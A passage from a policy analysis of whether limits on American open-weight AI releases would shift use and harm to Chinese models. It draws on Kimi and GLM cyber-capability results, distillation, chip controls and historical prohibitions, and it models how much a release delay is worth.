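The table also shows how the firms responded to known flaws. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot still released them, though under a restrictive licence. A licence gives Moonshot grounds to sue a company that misuses the model but won't deter a criminal.

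Zhipu had more warning, because CAISI reported in July that GLM-5.2 would help build exploits. In August, Zhipu said it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Zhipu worked with vetted security partners during the delay and then released the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The released model still didn't refuse requests to find and exploit flaws.

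Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but gave access only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. About five months later, anyone could download a model with comparable skills. This looks like what the displacement argument predicts, since one company held back a dangerous model and a less careful company released a similar one.

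But it isn't clear that Anthropic's restraint caused the release. Zhipu had been publishing steadily better models for years and would probably have built GLM-5.3 anyway. Anthropic's announcement may have encouraged Chinese developers, since the founder of the Chinese security company 360 argued publicly that China needed its own Mythos. But a public release of Mythos could have encouraged them just as much. The months of delay also gave defenders a head start they would not have had with an immediate open release.

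### Differences between firms

Many AI companies publish a safety framework, which sets out the capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards and what those safeguards would be. Zhipu was among the companies that promised to do this at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The nonprofit METR compared the published frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025, none of them Chinese. Zhang cautions that the frameworks are largely untested in practice and that companies might not keep to them under pressure. A company without a published framework is therefore less open about safety, but its models aren't necessarily more dangerous.

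The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers. In December 2025 its *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Zhipu and DeepSeek got a D and Alibaba a D−, but the American companies Meta and xAI also got a D. These grades largely reflect policies and disclosure, and they predate the 2026 models discussed here.

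On that evidence, a user who switched from OpenAI to DeepSeek would be moving to a less careful company, but one who switched from Meta to Zhipu would not. Western developers have also relaxed their precautions under commercial pressure, as Stability AI seems to have done when it stopped filtering sexual images from its training data. The displacement argument is strongest if a restriction removes the most careful open releases and leaves the others. A rule based on nationality could easily do that, while a restriction that applied only to models that failed a safety test would remove fewer of the careful ones.

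### Kimi K3.1 Pro

On October 23, 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores from Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
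| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot measured a dangerous capability, reduced it before an irreversible release and published the result, which is evidence against the premise that risky development would move to careless developers. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, considers such a frank account unusual for a model launch. Moonshot's reasoning resembles OpenAI's for gpt-oss, in that Moonshot said it didn't want to push the limits of what freely available models could do. By its own figures, the released version scored below DeepSeek's open model, and the version without the reduction would have scored above it.

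The cut was small, which supports the premise. Without it, the new model's score would have been 57.2 points higher than its predecessor's. The cut removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth, and the model Moonshot published still solved more than twice as many tasks as the previous one. These are Moonshot's own figures, and when it announced them, nobody outside the company could check them against the weights. A company that had to satisfy an outside evaluator might have had to cut much more.

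As with filtered image models, users may be able to restore the missing capability through further training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that developers can at most make this require more resources. The paper reports that removing dangerous material from training data has worked well for some biology topics but that one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. Whether it can work for hacking is an open question, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. One useful test would be to retrain the released Kimi K3.1 Pro on exploit code and measure how quickly it regained the 9.5 points.

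Moonshot removed some hacking skill from K3.1 Pro, but anyone who finds the model too weak for an attack can download DeepSeek's instead. The removal doesn't seem to have made K3.1 Pro uncompetitive. Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and by December 3 the model led open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). If a developer can remove some hacking skill without losing many customers, other developers have less reason to refuse to do the same.

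### What Chinese developers take from American models

Displacement can be large only if Chinese developers can also supply what an American limit withholds. The House committee doubts they could do this without help. It found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply data used to train Chinese ones. It cites federal investigations that found major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American frontier models.

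Sources disagree about how much distillation contributes to Chinese models' progress. In a November 2026 Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, an unnamed American official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

Evidence about particular models is mostly indirect. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Zhipu had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and that Zhipu didn't respond to a request for comment. Even if the suspicions are right, Chinese developers must be adding something of their own. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that GLM-5.1, an earlier model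 that Zhipu had allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, outperformed Opus 4.6 at finding and exploiting flaws in a private test.

Distillation may also pass on some of the effects of the original developer's safeguards. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot's alleged use of Claude Fable's outputs would explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests and poorly at hacking. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for attack code, so Claude's outputs would contain few examples for Kimi K3 to learn from. If so, safeguards on a closed American model also make its imitators less dangerous for a while. The effect can be brief, since Kimi K3.1 Pro scored much higher on hacking after three months and a good deal of further training.

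Restricting open weights wouldn't stop foreign developers from distilling American models, because distillation requires only a model's answers. Developers could still get those from an American company that kept its weights private but sold access. Blocking fraudulent accounts would slow them more than restricting weights would.

Chinese developers used to rely more on American open weights than they do now. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also published smaller models made by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on R1's outputs. An American limit on open weights in 2023 or 2024 might therefore have slowed some Chinese work, but Chinese developers now have little need to build on American weights.

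### Chips

Money is probably not the main obstacle to replacing American models. Zhipu's revenue was only $105 million in 2025, but CAISI notes that its market value rose from $7 billion at its January 2026 share sale to about $65 billion in July. The House committee says state funds and subsidised computing help leading Chinese developers absorb heavy losses.

Advanced chips are harder to obtain and come from few suppliers. For years, Chinese developers could legally avoid the American export controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. A rule targeting that practice took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

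The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. The effect would depend on how much each release improves. If each new model still came as close to the American frontier as before, releasing every twelve months instead of every six would make Moonshot's newest model about three months older on average. If each release only improved on the last by the same amount as before, Moonshot would progress at half its former speed and fall further behind every year. In that case, Moonshot would take much longer to fill the gap left by a limit on American releases.

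The estimate describes a complete loss of access, which the rule may not achieve. The government can grant licences, and some chips reach China illegally. American prosecutors have broken up one smuggling network, and Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300, an advanced export-controlled chip. How much computing power Chinese developers get by evading the controls is unknown.

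Chinese chips are a partial substitute for Nvidia's. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Huawei's chips and had gone back to Nvidia's for training, while using Huawei's to run the finished model. Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei chips, but training a frontier language model takes far more computing power. Both reports are old for this field, and Huawei's chips may have improved since.

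A chip shortage could also encourage open releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Chinese startups struggle to both serve their users and train their next models with a limited supply of chips, and publishing the weights lets other hosts serve some of those users. Chip controls may therefore weaken Chinese models while giving their developers another reason to publish them.

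### Whether Beijing will limit its own models

Chinese open models can replace American ones only as long as the Chinese government allows it. In June and early July 2026, the Ministry of Commerce led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and other companies about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Two of Reuters' sources said the talks covered both closed and more open models, and that limits might apply only to future models. At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay private or inside China.

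In a speech on July 17, Xi Jinping said that "we must … encourage open source and openness". His next point was about risk and keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended by calling for better protection against loss of control. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. Webster thinks some observers read too much into one line when they concluded that China had committed itself to open weights.

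Chinese officials could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so Webster infers that they considered the risks acceptable. Webster thinks fear of dissidents using open models is unlikely to change their minds, because the state already watches the internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change them. In *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026), the researcher Mark Witzke likewise expects that as open models approach Mythos's abilities, China "may make the same calculation as the US" and find them too dangerous to release.

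The Chinese government evidently hadn't made that calculation by late August, when Zhipu published GLM-5.3. If it does, an American limit would displace much less activity. This would apply only to capabilities that nobody has published yet, because neither government can recall the weights of GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro.

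## What the cases share, how they differ and what carries over to model weights

Displacement ranged from less than zero around policed street corners to nearly complete for Colombian coca. Many of the values below are rough, and "unknown" means no study cited here measured the value.

| Restriction | Displacement rate *d* | Danger ratio *k* | Duration of the effect | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
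| Hot-spot policing | Around or below 0 | Unknown | Unclear | Less crime |
| US Prohibition | 0.3 at first, about 0.65 later | Above 1 for poisoned liquor | Weaker within a few years | Disputed, possibly fewer deaths |
| South Africa's alcohol ban | Unknown (*dk* perhaps 0.5–0.75) | Unknown | Five weeks, the length of the ban | At least 14% fewer injury deaths |
| Spraying coca in Colombia | About 0.97, from a model | Unknown | Small throughout | Almost no change for users |
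| Seizing Colombian cocaine | About 0.5–0.67 | Unknown | At least three years | Less cocaine, more killings in Mexico |
| Afghan opium ban | Probably low at first | Unknown | Four years so far, weakening | Much less opium, poorer farmers |
| Closing methamphetamine suppliers, 1995 | Near 1 after 18 months | Unknown | 4 to 18 months | Large but brief fall in medical harm |
| Limits on cold medicines | Probably high | Perhaps below 1 for Americans | Unclear | Fewer home laboratories, no measurable change in use |
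| Fentanyl precursor controls | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly almost three years | Fewer deaths, cause disputed |
| New OxyContin pill | About 0.7–1 | About 1–2.6 | Harm grew for years | Probably a loss, but disputed |
| US assault-weapon ban (effect in Mexico) | Well below 1 | Unknown | Until the ban expired | Fewer killings near the border |
| Australia's gun ban | 0.04–0.23 between types of gun | Unknown | Lasting | Probably fewer gun suicides, total uncertain |
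| US rule on gun kits | Low by 2024 | Unknown | At least two years | Slower growth in home-made guns |
| Civitai's ban | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Suspension of Claude Fable 5 | Unknown, probably small toward Chinese models | Unknown | Under three weeks | Probably little harm prevented |

OxyContin is the only case with substantial evidence that displacement raised total harm, and it also has the highest estimated danger ratio. Most of the other disappointing restrictions achieved little, but didn't make things worse by moving the activity. Cocaine seizures did lead to more killings in Mexico, but that was because scarcity gave rival cartels more to fight over.

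The danger ratio, *k*, is unknown in most rows because researchers have usually measured how much activity moved, not how harmful it became. This is a serious gap for the AI debate because a release limit can raise total harm only if *k* is above 1.

### Why some restrictions leaked more than others

Displacement was high where users could immediately switch to something similar. Generic oxycodone and heroin were available when Purdue reformulated OxyContin, whereas a would-be mass shooter in Australia had few good replacements for a rapid-fire rifle. How close the substitute has to be depends on the use. Someone trying to break into a well-defended network may need the best model available, but most other users don't.

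Other suppliers also need the capacity to fill the gap. Mexican laboratories already produced most of the methamphetamine used in the United States when the states restricted the cold medicines used to make it. No country had enough poppy fields to replace the Afghan crop. American bootleggers took several years to build up their trade. Training a rival AI model takes chips, money and months of work, but once the model exists, its developer can supply the whole world.

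Restricting a chokepoint can have a large effect, though often a brief one. After the 1995 closures, methamphetamine producers found other distributors within 18 months and later changed their production method. Card companies could put strong pressure on Civitai because it relied on them to process payments, but people could share copies of its models without paying anyone. Advanced chips seem harder to replace, since Chinese developers are still short of them four years after the United States first restricted exports.

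Committed users carry on after casual ones give up, which is why heavy drinkers and people addicted to opioids are hard to deter. But a user can be committed to an activity without being tied to one supplier. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a company that builds an application on one developer's AI model. As the company learns that model's strengths and faults, adapting later models from the same family becomes cheaper than adapting a rival's. If most of this knowledge is also useful with other models, the original developer will find it harder to keep the company as a customer.

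Such knowledge would slow a move away from American models, but it would also keep users from coming back. Xu and colleagues cite a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen in August 2026, which means many developers already have experience that favours Qwen. They also note that Meta, which had published Llama's weights, released Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights. A company's commercial decision can therefore push users toward foreign models, as a law might.

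Finally, restrictions are harder to evade when neighbouring governments cooperate. Americans in dry counties bought alcohol in wet ones, and guns move from states with weak laws to states with strict ones. If Chinese controls caused the fentanyl shortage, they achieved what years of American enforcement alone had not. Beijing's policy toward its own labs could likewise affect displacement more than the details of an American release limit.

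These conditions often occur together, and there are too few cases to separate their effects. Afghanistan, for example, had both a dominant share of the market and a government that controlled the growing areas.

### Errors in measuring displacement

People overestimate displacement when they count the activity that moved but leave out the activity that stopped. Smuggled chips, re-uploaded models and out-of-state guns can be seen, but purchases that nobody made leave no record. Results are less pessimistic in studies that cover both. Windle and Farrell report that Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations and found no displacement in 68 of them and only partial displacement in the rest.

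A trend that was already under way can also be mistaken for displacement. On one site, posts of sexual deepfakes began rising about six weeks before the events that supposedly drove users there. Chinese models were gaining customers well before Fable 5 was suspended.

Critics of enforcement sometimes ignore that the cost of moving raises prices and deters some buyers. Ignoring this matters less for AI, where the main cost of switching is adapting a product to the new model.

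A mistake more specific to AI is to treat a change in what people use as a change in what developers build. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight, and replies that the supposed lawlessness of Chinese AI is largely a myth. Even if that reply is too generous to China, OpenAI's warning is a prediction, not a measurement of development that has moved. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), a game-theory study of AI users, developers and regulators, also acknowledges a gap here, since its model leaves out companies relocating and competition between groups of countries with different rules.

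Other errors make displacement look too small. Counting crimes on nearby streets misses offenders who moved across the city, and comparing sprayed with unsprayed parts of Colombia misses new coca in Peru. Studies that end early miss suppliers who need time to get organised, as bootleggers did. They can also miss growing harm, which is why the estimated effect of the OxyContin change looked much worse in 2017 than in 2013. A study of only one product, such as OxyContin, would have missed the switch to heroin.

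The studies of streets and physical goods probably understate how easily people would switch AI models, because distance hardly matters online. The usual evidence about AI, such as download shares and smuggling cases, is more likely to overstate how much activity a restriction displaced.

### Why free copying changes the calculation

A bootlegger has to distil twice as much to sell twice as much, but Moonshot can supply another copy of Kimi K3 with almost no work. Such easy copying makes the supply elasticity *e* extremely large in the earlier formula, *d* = *es* / (*es* + |*D*|). The displacement rate *d* then approaches 1 however small the unrestricted suppliers' share *s* is, as long as it is above zero.

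That result is misleading because the formula assumes that all suppliers offer the same product. It also measures total use, which is the wrong measure for the most serious kinds of misuse. Suppose ten equally capable models are free to download and a government removes nine. Total use may fall, but an attacker needs only one model and can still get one that is just as capable. If a government instead prevents the release of one new model that is far better than the rest, total use may barely change, even though attackers lose their most dangerous option.

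A skilled attacker without private access to a better model can get only as much help from AI as the best freely available model provides. Restricting a model's release keeps that help more limited until somebody else publishes an equally capable model. The length of that delay therefore matters more than the number of downloads the restriction prevents.

The number of users still matters for common harms such as sexual deepfakes and insecure code, because more users cause more damage. Cost also limits who can run a large model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips for Kimi K3, which puts it beyond most individuals unless they rent computing power. But this obstacle is shrinking. Gomes cites Stanford figures in which the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October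 2024.

A delay can also end without any rival release if someone steals the weights a company is withholding. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, though as of December 2025 they knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft.

### How much a delay is worth

Suppose publishing a model would cause 1 unit of harm a month, and a release limit keeps its capability out of circulation for 6 months. The limit avoids 6 units of harm in that time. Over a 36-month horizon, it reduces total harm as long as it raises harm in the remaining 30 months by less than 0.2 units a month, or 20 percent.

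More generally, if the limit buys a delay of *L* months over a horizon of *T* months, it pays as long as later harm rises by less than

*L* / (*T* − *L*).

| Delay | Harm avoided | Break-even rise over 36 months | Break-even rise over 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 0 units | 0% | 0% |
| 3 months | 3 units | 9% | 5% |
| 6 months | 6 units | 20% | 11% |
| 12 months | 12 units | 50% | 25% |
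| 18 months | 18 units | 100% | 43% |

This is the original test with time in place of volume. In the 6-month example, the capability is available for 30 of the 36 months anyway, so *d* is 0.83. If each of those months is 20 percent more harmful than it would have been, *k* is 1.2 and *dk* is 1.

The longer horizon makes limits look worse because it assumes that the added harm continues to the end, but better models would soon replace whichever model the limit had made more popular. If the added harm lasted only 12 months, a 6-month delay would be worthwhile unless it raised harm during that year by more than 50 percent.

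A release limit would affect later harm less than a simple comparison of safeguards suggests. A determined attacker would use whichever was more useful, the American model or its foreign rival, and the limit would remove only the American option. The people most likely to become more harmful are those who use whatever is convenient and stop when it refuses. If they would have caused a tenth of later harm and the limit doubled the harm they caused, total later harm would rise by 10 percent, which is half the break-even figure for a 6-month delay.

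Harm could rise much more if the limit changed what foreign developers built. The limit might bring them enough money or users to train a dangerous model sooner, or discourage them from testing it properly.

### What people do with the extra time

The calculation so far assumes that harm continues at a steady rate after the capability becomes public, but often it won't. A model that finds software flaws may be most dangerous in its first year, before defenders have fixed the flaws it can find. If all the harm comes in that year, a 6-month delay postpones the harm without reducing the total over 36 months.

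The delay would then help only if defenders used it to prepare. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that the same capability can pose an acceptable or unacceptable risk depending on how resilient society is when the developer releases the model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly treats adaptation as a way to make open releases tolerable. In the steady-harm example, if preparation during the delay reduced all later harm by 10 percent, the limit could raise the harm of each remaining month by up to 33 percent without failing, instead of 20 percent.

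Who has access during the delay therefore matters. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between attackers and defenders over software flaws. An attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, but a defender has to find it, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Giving both sides a better model at the same time doesn't change the fact that attackers have fewer steps. Withholding it from both doesn't help either, because each still has the previous generation. Defenders do best when they get the new model first.

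Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is a practical example. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before Anthropic released the model to the public. Their broader result is less certain because they asked a panel of language models to estimate how much AI helps each side.

Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender finishes in time. Let *μ* be the rate at which defenders put protection in place, *λ* the rate at which attackers obtain an equivalent model, and *τ* the time before public release. If both events are equally likely to happen at any moment, the chance that the defender finishes before either the attacker gets a substitute or the model becomes public is

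*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)),

where *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and not the supply elasticity.

If defenders take 4.8 months on average (*μ* = 2.5 a year) and attackers take 6 months (*λ* = 2 a year), a 6-month head start gives a 50 percent chance of success. Extending the head start to a year raises that chance only to 55 percent, because attackers will often have found a substitute by then. Keeping the head start at 6 months and making defenders twice as fast raises the chance to 69 percent. Helping defenders install patches faster may therefore be worth more than prolonging the limit.

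Commey also uses the model to challenge release limits. Rich criminal groups and governments can steal an AI model, distil it or buy access through intermediaries, while a small hospital's security team probably can't. In Commey's baseline, attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and defenders about 1.43. After one year, 39 percent of these attackers and 50 percent of defenders would have access only because of an immediate release. Unskilled attackers might have no other way to get the capability. If so, the release would help nearly all of them.

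Which effect matters more depends on numbers nobody has measured. Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards was best in 44 percent of them, giving defenders a head start in 31 percent, controlled access in 18 percent and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7 percent. These percentages aren't probabilities, and they changed considerably when Commey widened or narrowed the range of assumptions. The result also matters less when the substitute is an open release, because attackers and defenders can download it on the same day.

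### Models of unilateral restraint

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a country that pauses development while a rival continues. A pause is a stronger measure than withholding weights, but the analysis helps explain how long a lead can last. The rival advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. As the rival catches up, it has less to learn from the leader and slows down.

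If diffusion closes a share *δ* of the gap each month, and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the rival's own research when the leader stops, the rival catches up after

ln(1 + *u*) / *δ* months.

With *δ* at 13 percent and *u* at 3.9, a rival that is 6 months behind when the leader stops needs about 12 months to catch up. A company that withholds its weights normally keeps developing and selling better models, so its rivals can keep learning from it. On this reasoning, the delay from a release limit is closer to 6 months than to 12.

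Gan's model also shows how restraint by one country could backfire even if no users or companies moved. In its illustrative figures, the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent when both countries race at full speed. A monthly cap on the leader's risk lowers the danger from the leader's own systems but raises the total probability to 97 percent, because it slows the leader late in the race and lets a less safe rival catch up when the systems are most dangerous. An early 12-month pause devoted to safety research lowers the total to 29 percent.

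Much of that benefit depends on assuming that the race and the danger both end as soon as one country reaches the final stage. If the rival carries on, the same pause reduces the probability only from 99 to 94 percent. Gan takes several inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't present these numbers as estimates. In Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the value of extra time also depends on how productive safety research is, and nobody has measured how much that research reduces risk.

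A rule can also make AI less safe without driving developers abroad. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a company that adapts its model for a particular field. In a numerical example, a weak safety requirement on the second company alone made the final product less safe in two of three fields, because it changed how much the two companies invested. Regulators should therefore check whether developers the rule doesn't cover reduce their effort, as well as whether activity moves elsewhere.

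### What this means for the three kinds of limit

**Release limits.** The AI Security Institute estimates a four-to-seven-month lag in cyber capability, which suggests that limiting a frontier release could provide a similar delay. Over 36 months, a delay of that length would break even if later harm rose by 12.5 to 24 percent. Commey notes that the institute's internal tests between January and September 2025 found a gap of six to ten months, which would have put the break-even at 20 to 38 percent. Release limits therefore provide less delay than they did a year ago.

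Restricting weights achieves even this delay only when the model is better than anything already free to download. The best American open models are behind the best Chinese ones, so blocking their release would not delay skilled attackers. It could still do harm by preventing relatively careful releases such as gpt-oss. A blanket ban would block many such models, while a rule that covered only models more dangerous than the best open one would avoid most of that harm.

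Banning American companies from using or hosting Chinese models would barely delay attackers' access to dangerous capabilities, since they could still download the weights elsewhere. A ban could reduce harm from ordinary use if the American replacements wrote safer code, and the original volume-based test is a better guide to that effect. But defenders are more likely than criminals to obey a ban. If a government also limited American releases, it would create the imbalance that Commey describes, in which attackers can use a capable open model and defenders have none.

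Input controls that slowed Chinese developers would directly delay what attackers can download, because those developers publish the best open models and the strongest American models are closed. If the controls delayed each new open capability by 3 months, their break-even over 36 months would be 9 percent. If an American release limit alone caused a 6-month delay and input controls extended it to 9 months, the limit's break-even would rise from 20 to 33 percent.

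In Gan's model, in which the leader pauses, halving diffusion extends the rival's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the rival's research capacity extends it only to 13.3. This gives some support for controlling distillation as well as chips, though the comparison depends on assuming that the rival initially gets 81 percent of its progress from diffusion.

Slowing AI development doesn't always make it safer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that giving each company more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but can either raise or lower the risk of disaster when it arrives, depending on how many companies are competing. By the same reasoning, a chip shortage would delay advanced AI without necessarily making developers more careful. Chinese companies could also still publish the weights of models they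 have already trained, even if they never obtained another Nvidia chip.
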